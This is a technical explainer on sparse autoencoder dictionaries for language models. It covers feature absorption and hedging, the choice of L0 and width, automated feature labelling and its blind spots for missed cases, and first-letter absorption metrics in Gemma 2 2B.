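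The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and about 50 to 100 in the second half. No dictionary matched the linear probe. Chanin and colleagues warn against reading these ranges as the optimal L0, because the best value also differed by letter. It was about 30 to 50 for many letters, but the lowest L0 available for rare letters such as Z.

A likely reason is that false firings lower precision more for rare concepts. Suppose a latent fires on every token that fits its label and on 0.1% of the tokens that don't. If 10% of tokens fit, its precision is 99%. If only 0.2% fit, its precision is 67%. A stricter threshold would help the rare letter a lot and the common one very little, but both have to share a dictionary with one average sparsity.

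Choosing by F1 also means treating precision and recall as equally important. A latent with 95% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.74, and so does one with 60% precision and 95% recall. The second is much better for an alarm because it misses 5% of cases instead of 40%.

### Narrow dictionaries mix features

Absorption becomes more common as dictionaries get wider, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that narrow dictionaries have a different problem. When a dictionary has no latent available for a feature, training mixes part of that feature into the latents of features correlated with it. This effect, which they call feature hedging, comes from the reconstruction error, so it appears even without any pressure towards sparsity.

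The toy parent and child from the account of absorption can illustrate it. The parent $\phi_1$ occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with the child $\phi_2$ on another 5%. Now suppose the SAE has only one latent, with no offsets, and that it uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder:

$$d = \cos\theta\,\phi_1 + \sin\theta\,\phi_2.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent tracks the parent alone, which is what a labeller would want. The average squared error is

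$$0.20\,(1-\cos^2\theta) + 0.05\,\bigl(2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2\bigr),$$

and it is lowest at an angle of about 13 degrees, where the latent contains some of the child:

| Input | Share of inputs | Error of the parent's direction | Error of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

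The mixture is slightly wrong on every input that contains the parent, but it nearly halves the large error that occurs when the child is also present. At the best angle, the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies, the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder.

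Raising the L1 penalty does not prevent this. The latent fires on the same inputs with or without the child's component, because the child never occurs alone.

Hedging and absorption change the parent's latent in opposite ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Does the child have its own latent? | Yes | No |
| Encoder of the parent's latent | Subtracts the child's direction | Adds some of the child's direction |
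| Decoder of the parent's latent | Keeps the parent's direction | Adds some of the child's direction |
| Source in the training | Pressure towards sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse as the dictionary becomes | Wider | Narrower |

A hedged latent for "starts with S" would therefore fire more strongly on "short" than on other S-words. This would not lower its recall, but using its decoder direction to change the model's behaviour would also push the model slightly towards "short".

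Hedging can occur whenever features are correlated, even without a strict hierarchy. If two features often occur together but each also occurs alone, the latent for one may fire on the other and lose precision. Chanin and colleagues found that a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this when the correlation was weak. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one picks up a negative component of the other, and the penalty does not help. The latent then fires more weakly on the rare inputs where both features are present, and can miss its own feature there. A labeller who attributed these misses to absorption would find no absorbing latent.

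To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued the training for 250 million tokens. They trained an unextended copy on the same tokens for comparison. If the old latents had been holding parts of features that now had their own latents, their decoder directions should lose those parts. The hedging degree measures this loss:

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\bigl(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\bigr).$$

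Here $L$ is the number of original latents, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two copies' decoder directions for latent $i$. $P_{\text{new}}$ projects this difference onto the directions of the new latents, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects it onto 64 random directions as a chance baseline. Comparing decoders is better than comparing encoders because absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

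In tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below. It fell as the dictionaries grew but never reached zero. One example came from adding a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction seemed to track "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link stylesheets and other files.

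The hedging degree is less useful to a labeller because it can also rise when a latent splits. If a new latent took over capital L from a general latent for L, the general latent's decoder direction would move away from the capital-L direction and the hedging degree would rise, although Bricken and colleagues considered such splitting mostly harmless. What they call a useful summary partly overlaps with what Chanin and colleagues call hedging. A broad latent is a fair summary if its label names everything it mixes, but misleading if the label names only the largest part.

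Making the dictionary wide enough to avoid hedging altogether does not look feasible. Chanin and colleagues cite *Scaling Monosemanticity* as evidence that even extremely wide dictionaries lack latents for some features.

### A wrong L0 mixes features too

An SAE can mix several features into one latent even when its dictionary has a latent for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that this happens when L0 is lower than the number of features present on an average input. The SAE then can't activate a latent for each feature present, so it can reduce reconstruction error further if each active latent also includes part of the features that usually occur with its own.

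In one toy model, five features were each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE was started from this correct solution, but training it with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first feature, or a negative component of it when the correlation was negative.

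A larger toy model had 50 features, with 11 present on an average input. At an L0 of 5, an SAE with the correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE with mixed latents had an error of 2.73. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would favour the trained SAE over the correct dictionary. A labeller therefore can't rely on low reconstruction error to show that the latents track separate features.

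An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but it affects fewer latents. In this toy model, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every latent was affected at 5. An SAE whose L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

For a language model the true number is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that doesn't require it, the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

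$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert,$$

where $n$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions overlap and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the toy model it was lowest at the true value of 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. K-sparse probes, tested on more than 100 classification tasks, also performed best at an L0 of about 200. They conclude that most public dictionaries are too sparse; many have an L0 below 100.

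That recommendation seems to conflict with the first-letter results, where single latents did best at an L0 between 25 and 100. But the dictionaries, concepts and tests all differed. At least one of the comparisons that favoured an L0 of 200 used probes with 16 latents. Such a probe can combine the pieces of a split feature, add an absorbing latent to cover cases the main latent misses, or give little weight to a latent that fires too often. A labeller using a single latent can't do any of this, so the first-letter results are the closer guide for that use.

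There may be no L0 that suits every latent. In a Gemma dictionary with an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that some latents were cleaner than at an L0 of 200, while others mixed more features. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, which would fit with the best L0 differing from letter to letter. They also note that $c_{\text{dec}}$ sometimes changes little over a wide range of L0 values. It is therefore better for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best one.

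### Which dictionary for which purpose

For a rare or very specific concept, a wide dictionary is the only reasonable choice, because a narrow one probably has no latent for it. For example, the latent for base64 strings that encode text did not exist at a width of 512. However, in a wide dictionary, latents for general concepts are more likely to have split or to miss cases. Some of the extra latents may also track combinations produced by the dictionary's training, such as "red triangle" alongside "red" and "triangle", rather than units the model itself uses.

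When one latent should represent a broad concept, the narrower of two adequate dictionaries is usually better. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma 2 2B reported for a token by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and raising the latent for another letter to its usual level. This worked better with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents than about 65,000, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. The narrower dictionaries' latents also had higher F1. Even then, the edit changed the answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Going much narrower seems unwise, at least in Gemma 2 2B, where the hedging results showed severe mixing at 4,096 latents and below.

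Someone exploring a layer without a particular concept in mind can use both a narrow and a wide dictionary. Bricken and colleagues suggest starting with broad latents to learn what kinds of behaviour exist, then turning to a wider dictionary for the details. If a broad latent is labelled "base64" and three latents in the wider dictionary fire on the same strings, the labeller can compare the three to see which distinctions the broad label leaves out.

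For detection, a group of latents often works better than one, and using a group makes a higher L0 more attractive. The labeller can add latents with a k-sparse probe until F1 stops rising, then check the group's recall on the kind of text where the detector will run. If recall is still too low in every available dictionary, the obvious alternative is a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations. On the first-letter task, such a probe had a higher F1 than the best single latent in every Gemma Scope dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested.

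## Labelling a feature from examples, and why missed cases stay hidden

People usually label a dictionary's latents from dashboards. A dashboard is a page of text excerpts on which one latent fired, typically with the strongest firings first and the firing tokens highlighted. The labeller looks for what the highlighted tokens have in common. If they include "sun", "small" and "seven", the label might be "starts with S".

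A dictionary can have millions of latents, so language models now do much of this work. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline with three steps:

1. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and its SAE, and record where each latent fires.
2. They show a language model 40 excerpts on which the latent fires, each 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. The model writes a description.
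3. They give a language model this description and a mixture of new excerpts, and ask it which ones make the latent fire. The score reflects how often it is right.

The SAE processes every token in the sample, but whoever writes a feature's description sees only excerpts chosen because the feature fires in them. The highlighted tokens can reveal poor precision, but they can't reveal cases where the feature should have fired and didn't, even if the labeller reads 400 firings instead of 40.

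A missed case can still appear by chance in the surrounding text, such as an unhighlighted "short" a few words before a highlighted "sun". It is easy to overlook because the highlighting draws attention to other words.

The label also depends on which firings are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest firings were concise and good at ruling out excerpts where the latent doesn't fire, but fitted the weaker firings badly. Sampling evenly across all strengths sometimes produced descriptions that were too broad. A broader label usually has more missed cases. For example, if a latent for lowercase l is labelled "starts with L", words starting with a capital L count as missed cases.

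Whether a latent fires at all depends on the text in the sample. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens, but only 1% never fired on another collection of text that was closer to the SAE's training data.

### How many silent tokens someone would have to read

A labeller could look for missed cases by reading random tokens on which the latent is silent. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of tokens fit the label, and that the latent misses 5% of those and never fires on anything else. A million tokens then divide up as follows:

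| | Fits the label | Does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 9,500 | 0 | 9,500 |
| Latent stays silent | 500 | 990,000 | 990,500 |

About one silent token in 2,000 is a missed case. If $q$ is this share, the chance of meeting at least one missed case among $n$ random silent tokens is $1-(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance, the labeller needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q},$$

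which is roughly 6,000 tokens here. If only one token in 10,000 fits the label, it is about 600,000.

Someone who stops after reading 1,000 silent tokens and finding no missed cases can be 95% confident only that missed cases make up less than about 0.3% of silent tokens. The latent fires on only 0.95% of all tokens, so its recall could still be as low as 76%.

Starting from tokens that fit the label takes much less work. One in 20 of those tokens is a missed case, so a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The labeller only needs a way to find tokens that fit the label that doesn't depend on the latent.

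Both calculations assume that the tokens are independent draws from the text where the latent will be used. This assumption matters for absorption because the missed cases are systematic. If all 500 missed cases above are the word "short", a sample without that word will show perfect recall, however large it is. If the 59 test words come from a list of 1,000 different S-words, the chance that "short" is among them is about 6%, not 95%. Running text has a similar problem, since "short" may appear dozens of times in an article about short selling and not at all in the next ten articles. Tokens from many documents are therefore a better test than the same number from a few.

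### Where automated scoring gets its silent examples

Automated scoring does include silent inputs, but how many missed cases they contain depends on how researchers choose them. The common methods give the scoring model different tasks:

| Method | Task for the scoring model | Silent inputs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the latent's activation on each token | Often only the tokens around firings |
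| Detection | Decide whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt | Whole excerpts without a firing |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones on which the latent fires | Wrongly marked tokens |

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing partly because simulation focuses on cases where the latent fires. Both methods are also much cheaper than simulation. The researchers estimate that detection costs about $590 per 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, while the cheaper form of simulation costs about $3,600.

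They report that detection measures both the precision and the recall of a description. The description's recall is the share of the latent's firings that it predicts, which corresponds to the latent's precision. The description's precision is the share of predicted firings that occur, which corresponds to the latent's recall.

Detection can therefore reveal a missed case. If a silent excerpt contains "short" and the description is "starts with S", the scoring model should predict that the latent fires and be marked wrong. But the test must include such an excerpt, and researchers often draw the silent excerpts at random. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) draws them this way and finds that the ten highest-scoring latents from one draw of examples overlap with those from another only about as much as expected by chance.

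Suppose a concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens and the latent misses half of its occurrences. A test with 100 random excerpts of 32 tokens each, chosen from text where the latent doesn't fire, has about a 15% chance of including a missed case. If it includes none, the latent can get the same score as one with perfect recall. If a missed case appears, it adds one wrong answer in a test of 200 excerpts. That lowers the score by half a percentage point and looks like an ordinary mistake by the scoring model.

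Random silent excerpts are better at exposing a vague description. A label such as "common nouns in varied contexts" fits much random text, so the scoring model will predict many firings that don't occur. Silent excerpts that resemble the firing ones would make a harder test and would be more likely to include missed cases. Paulo and colleagues say the choice of silent examples needs more work.

### Measuring recall with newly written text

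A direct way to measure recall is to write new inputs on which the latent should fire and count how often it does. Tian, Tian and Hu automated this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each latent, they collected 15 excerpts in which it fired, including the ten where it fired most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

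Tian and colleagues gave the generating model no label because they wanted to measure only the latent's reliability. With a label, a low result could also mean that the label was wrong. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

They applied the test to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents. Most of the 2,061 latents they measured had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. A labeller who relied on the interpretability score would not have known that these 82 latents missed so many cases. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability score was only 0.24.

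A latent might also fail to activate because the generated text was poor. To check this, Tian and colleagues asked annotators, at least one of them a member of the team, to compare texts with examples that had activated a latent, without knowing where each text came from. The annotators judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

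Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of about 65,000 and between 0.85 and 0.87 at about a million. At a fixed width, sensitivity rose with L0. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents fire. In a separate comparison, wider dictionaries also had lower sensitivity across the seven types of SAE. But Paulo and colleagues found that wider dictionaries get higher interpretability scores. Choosing a dictionary by that score can therefore favor one whose latents miss more cases.

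The effects of width and L0 are what one would expect if absorption caused many of the misses. But Tian and colleagues did not test whether another latent represented the feature instead in each missed case, so their results do not show how much of the decline is due to absorption.

The averages also cover only some latents. Tian and colleagues left out those that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when an excerpt was shortened. The shortening test removed 51% of the remaining latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. The trend held with other cut-offs for this test, but the averages provide little information about rare latents or those that depend on long passages.

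High sensitivity doesn't guarantee high recall for a label either. The generating model imitates firings and is instructed not to introduce new kinds of variation, so if "short" never appears among the firings, the new texts may not include it. The test also uses only ten texts, so a latent that misses 5% of relevant inputs at random would still fire on all ten about 60% of the time.

A labeller can learn more from the method by generating one set of texts from the firing examples and another from the label. If the latent fires on the example-based texts but often fails to fire on the label-based ones, the label is probably too broad, or the missed cases are of a kind that the examples don't include. If it often fails to fire on both sets, narrowing the label to match the examples won't be enough.

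### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

A high interpretability score also doesn't establish that the dictionary has found features of the model. The experiment that Shi and colleagues cite for this point comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and for comparison trained others while restricting one part to random values:

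- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

For each of 200 latents per SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 of the excerpts on which the latent fired most strongly. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to classify 50 excerpts on which the latent fired and 50 random ones on which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the scores as 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. In the detailed results for BatchTopK, the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88. All the interpretability scores come from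 a single training run.

A score near 0.9 is not evidence that an SAE's decoder directions match the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen decoder has essentially no chance of containing a direction close to any particular feature, yet its latents were almost as easy to describe as those of a fully trained SAE.

But this doesn't mean that descriptions of random latents score as well as descriptions of trained ones, because a soft-frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn. A description of when a latent fires can then be accurate even if the latent's decoder direction is mostly random. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

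The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because a latent can still learn a substantial part of a feature's direction. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

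The result with the frozen encoder is a more relevant warning for someone searching a large dictionary for a named concept. Korznikov and colleagues picked the latent that best separated examples of a concept from other text, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. Its average accuracy was 72% with the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 64% with the frozen random encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. With so many latents to choose from, some will match a concept moderately well by chance.

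None of these results shows whether restricted SAEs miss more cases than trained ones. The interpretability test used random excerpts where the latent did not activate, so two latents with very different recall could have scored the same. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training frozen versions alongside any new type of SAE. Anyone who relies on an interpretability score of 0.9 should compare it with such a baseline, not only with 0.5.

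### A labelling procedure that looks for missed cases

For "starts with S", a word list supplies inputs that fit the label. Labels such as "sarcasm" or "harmful request" have no such list, so the labeller has to assemble one. The following procedure works for both kinds:

1. Write the label from firings of all strengths. Specify whether it applies to tokens, words or whole passages, and choose the activation above which the latent counts as firing.
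2. Check the unhighlighted tokens in the excerpts for any that fit the label. Forty excerpts of 32 tokens can contain over 1,200 silent tokens, which is far too few to rule out missed cases but costs little to check.
3. List narrower concepts that the label covers, starting with the most common. Those are the most likely to have latents of their own. For "starts with S" they are common S-words, and for "harmful request" they might be requests about weapons, fraud or self-harm.
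4. Collect several inputs for each narrower concept, in different contexts, from sources that don't depend on the latent. These can be word lists, annotated datasets or texts that a language model writes from the label. Read a sample of the generated texts to check that they fit.
5. Run these inputs through the model and SAE, and count the silent ones separately for each narrower concept. An overall recall of 95% could mean scattered failures or complete silence on one common word.
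6. Search ordinary text for cases that the list left out. A language model or a linear probe can select silent tokens that seem to fit the label, and a person can read the selection. If one in 20 selected tokens is a missed case, reading 59 gives the same chance of finding one as reading about 6,000 random silent tokens did in the earlier illustration.
7. Note which other latents fire on the missed cases. If the same one fires every time the main latent misses "short", it may be the absorbing latent. Firing together is not enough to prove it.
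8. If the missed cases follow a simple rule, narrow the label and test it again on new inputs. If they don't, keep the label and record the exceptions next to it.

To estimate recall, the labeller also needs a random sample of inputs that fit the label, drawn from the kind of text where the latent will be used. The cases from step 6 can't be used for this, because that search was designed to find failures. The finished entry might read: "Starts with S; tokens with activation above 1; recall 94% on 2,000 S-tokens from news articles; doesn't fire on *short*."

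## Measuring absorption on a concept with known answers

A latent for the word "short" fires whenever that word appears, whether or not it has absorbed anything. So if the latent labelled "starts with S" misses "short" and the "short" latent fires, the labeller still doesn't know whether the "short" latent carries the first-letter information, or whether the model uses that information. Chanin and colleagues developed a test for both, using a concept whose answers anyone can check.

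### Why first letters suit the test

A program can read a token's first letter from its spelling, so the labels avoid the borderline cases and annotator disagreements that would arise with a concept like sarcasm. The model's vocabulary provides thousands of examples. The hierarchy is also clear, because every word has exactly one first letter and a latent for a single word is therefore the child of only one of 26 parents. Each dictionary allows 26 separate tests, one for each letter.

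The model, however, receives each token as a number, its place in the vocabulary, and has to learn in training that the token for "short" starts with S. If it hadn't learned this, an SAE would have no first-letter feature to find. Chanin and colleagues therefore tested Gemma 2 2B, giving it ten solved examples before each question. The model named first letters with high accuracy for tokens of every length, but it got worse at spelling out whole tokens as they got longer. A test of fifth letters, for example, would have made it hard to tell the SAE's failures from the model's.

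### The prompt, the probe and the measure of the answer

Each token, with or without a leading space, goes into a prompt that starts with solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unfinished line, such as "dog has the first letter:". The model should continue with D.

Chanin and colleagues read the residual stream activation at the token "dog" and measure the answer at the end of the prompt. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. They train a linear probe for each letter on these activations and, as with the k-sparse probes, evaluate only on held-out tokens.

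To find out what a latent contributes to the answer, they insert the SAE into the model, so that later layers receive the reconstruction in place of the original activation. The reconstruction is never perfect, and its errors alone could change the answer, so they add the error back. This leaves the model's output unchanged until they change a latent. They then ablate one latent, setting its activation to zero, and look at the answer again.

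They measure the answer in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If $g_l$ is the logit of letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter, the measure is

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l,$$

the correct letter's logit minus the average of the other 25. If S has a logit of 20 and the others average 10, $m$ is 10. Each drop of 1 in $m$ divides the odds of the correct letter against a typical wrong one by about 2.7.

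One could subtract the highest wrong logit instead of the average, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose an ablation leaves the logit for S at 20 but raises the logit for T from 10 to 20. The model now gives S and T equal logits, but the average wrong logit has risen by only 0.4, so $m$ has fallen by the same amount. If $m$ used the highest wrong logit, it would have fallen from 10 to 0. Chanin and colleagues compared both versions in layers 0 to 3 and found nearly the same pattern of absorption rates. The average gave slightly lower rates, and they kept it.

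### A latent that misses "short"

The clearest case comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, latent 1085 fires on "short", as it does on variants such as "SHORT".

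The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the probe direction for S. That is only about a fifth of the similarity of latent 6510. But Chanin and colleagues report that latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510, presumably meaning the usual strength of 6510 on other S-words, since it is silent on this one. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation times this similarity, if its decoder direction has length one. The two differences therefore cancel:

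| | Latent 6510 on a typical S-word | Latent 1085 on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, relative to latent 6510 | 1 | about 5 |
| Similarity to the probe direction | about 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Contribution along the probe direction | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

In the toy model, the absorbing latent's decoder was an equal mixture of parent and child, with a similarity of 0.71 to the parent. Here the first letter is a small part of what the latent adds, because "short" also has a meaning, a part of speech and other properties. A labeller who ranks latents by similarity to the probe would notice latent 6510 but could easily miss latent 1085.

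Similarity to a probe doesn't show that the model uses the component, so Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents that fire on "short", one at a time. Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. A drop of 6 divides the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by about 400.

There is still another explanation. Ablating latent 1085 removes most of the information that the word is "short", and a model that no longer knows which word it has can't spell it. The effect might then have nothing to do with an absorbed first-letter direction. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the latent before ablating it. If $d$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p$ is the probe direction, both of length one, the altered direction is

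$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p.$$

Ablating the altered latent removes everything that latent 1085 contributes except its component along $p$, and this no longer had a significant effect. Latent 1085's effect on naming the first letter therefore depends mostly on the component along $p$, even though, with a similarity of 0.12, that component makes up only $0.12^2$, or 1.4%, of the squared length of $d$.

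The main latent does not activate, a more specific latent contains the parent feature's direction, and the model's answer depends on that component. These findings are good evidence of absorption for one word in one dictionary.

### From one case to a rate

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues turned the case into a procedure that they could run on every letter and dictionary:

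1. Find the main latents for the letter with a k-sparse probe. If the feature has split, for example into uppercase and lowercase, this gives a group of latents instead of one.
2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200 of them, draw 200 at random and estimate the total from those.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating each latent. Real ablation would need one run of the model per latent, so they use integrated gradients, an approximation that adds up the measure's sensitivity to a latent as its activation goes from zero to its actual value.
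4. Take the latent whose ablation lowers $m$ the most. Count the token as absorbed if this latent's similarity to the probe direction is above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Without the first step, splitting would look like absorption. A main latent for lowercase l misses "Louise", but the latent for capital L belongs to the same group and fires on it, so the token never reaches the ablation step.

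An invented example shows what the final number includes. Suppose the test set has 500 tokens that start with S, and the probe classifies 480 of them correctly. The main latents are silent on 96 of the 480, and the ablations give these results:

| Result of the ablations | Tokens | Counted as absorbed? |
|---|---|---|
| One latent leads by at least 1.0 and is similar enough to the probe | 60 | Yes |
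| Two latents have large effects of about the same size | 14 | No |
| No latent has a large effect | 12 | No |
| One latent leads clearly but isn't similar enough to the probe | 10 | No |

The absorption rate is 60 out of 480, or 12.5%. The main latents miss 96 of the 480 tokens that the probe detects, so the label fails 20% of the time. Absorption as defined here accounts for 60 of those misses, or about 63%. This share is more useful for deciding whether a dictionary with less absorption would help, because the other misses may have other causes. The published rate corresponds to neither the 20% nor the 63%.

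Like any figure from a word list, it can also understate how often the main latents miss S-words in running text.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at examples. They report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well, as would nearly any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05. The similarity threshold is a very weak requirement, since about one random direction in nine would meet it. They use it mainly as a filter to avoid running some ablations. Most of the absorbing latents they found had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15, which random directions would seldom reach.

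### Rates by width, L0 and architecture

Chanin and colleagues computed the absorption rate for the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, in layers 0 to 17. The rate was higher in the wider dictionaries and at lower L0, as would be expected if absorption occurs because it lets a dictionary use fewer active latents. They saw no obvious pattern across layers.

Absorption differed greatly between letters, and which letters were affected varied widely from one dictionary to another. A low average therefore doesn't show that a particular label is reliable.

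Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on Llama. Absorption occurred in all of these, so it isn't peculiar to one design. But the researchers had only enough computing power to train a few SAEs, which is too few to rank the designs, especially since the L0 of the L1 SAEs ranged from 25 to 50 on Qwen and from 27 to 110 on Llama.

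Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs that includes a modified absorption score. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and an L0 of 20 to 1,000. In Gemma, absorption again decreased as L0 rose. It grew with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once. Absorption also grew with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents.

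Absorption falls at high L0, but sparser dictionaries score better on other tests in the set, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise.

### Why the rate is probably too low

Chanin and colleagues say their rate is probably an underestimate because it covers only the most obvious form of absorption. A token counts only if none of the main latents activates, which excludes partial absorption. A token also doesn't count if several absorbing latents share the parent's direction, because no single latent then stands out clearly from the others.

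In the invented example, 14 of the uncounted misses might be shared absorption. Suppose the main latents also fire only weakly on another 48 tokens because more specific latents supply most of the first-letter direction. Counting both groups would raise the rate from 12.5% to $(60 + 14 + 48)/480$, or about 25%. But the 48 tokens count as misses only if the labeller's activation cut-off is above zero. Chanin and colleagues prefer the strict rate for judging a latent as a classifier, and a rate that includes partial absorption for judging how much absorption a dictionary contains.

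The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. The model answers at the end of the prompt, so it has to copy the first letter there from the token in question, using attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. Chanin and colleagues replaced activations at different layers and positions in a sample prompt, observed the effect on the answer, and found that the copying happened at around layer 18. After that, ablating a latent at the original token has little effect on the answer, even if the latent has absorbed the first letter. An absorption rate near zero in layer 20 would therefore not be evidence of a good dictionary. Using the test on another model or question requires finding the corresponding layer first.

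### A score that doesn't need ablation

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a score that works in every layer and includes partial and shared absorption. They replaced the ablation with a calculation that Chanin and colleagues had proposed as an alternative, based on how much each latent adds along the probe direction. If latent $i$ has activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, its contribution is

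$$c_i = a_i\,(d_i \cdot p).$$

Let $M$ be the sum of the main latents' contributions, and $A$ the sum of the contributions from absorbing latents. A token counts only if the probe classifies it correctly and $M$ is smaller than the projection of the model's own activation onto $p$, meaning that the main latents don't account for all of the feature. Its score is then

$$\frac{A}{A + M},$$

and it is zero for other tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The dictionary's score is the average over both kinds. *SAEBench* reports one minus this average so that higher is better, and a published 0.93 therefore means an absorption score of 0.07.

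The formulas allow for thresholds on how similar an absorbing latent must be to the probe, how much the absorbing latents must contribute in total, and how many of them may count. But in the published settings, none of these thresholds excludes anything. Every latent outside the main group counts as absorbing if its contribution is positive. Four invented tokens show how this differs from the original metric:

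| Token | Main latents' contribution | Other positive contributions | Absorbed in the original metric? | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent takes over | 0 | 6 from one latent | Yes | 1.00 |
| Two latents take over together | 0 | 3 from each of two latents | No | 1.00 |
| The main latent fires weakly | 2 | 4 from one latent | No | 0.67 |
| Unrelated latents overlap slightly with the probe | 6 | 1.5 in total from 30 latents | No | 0.20 |

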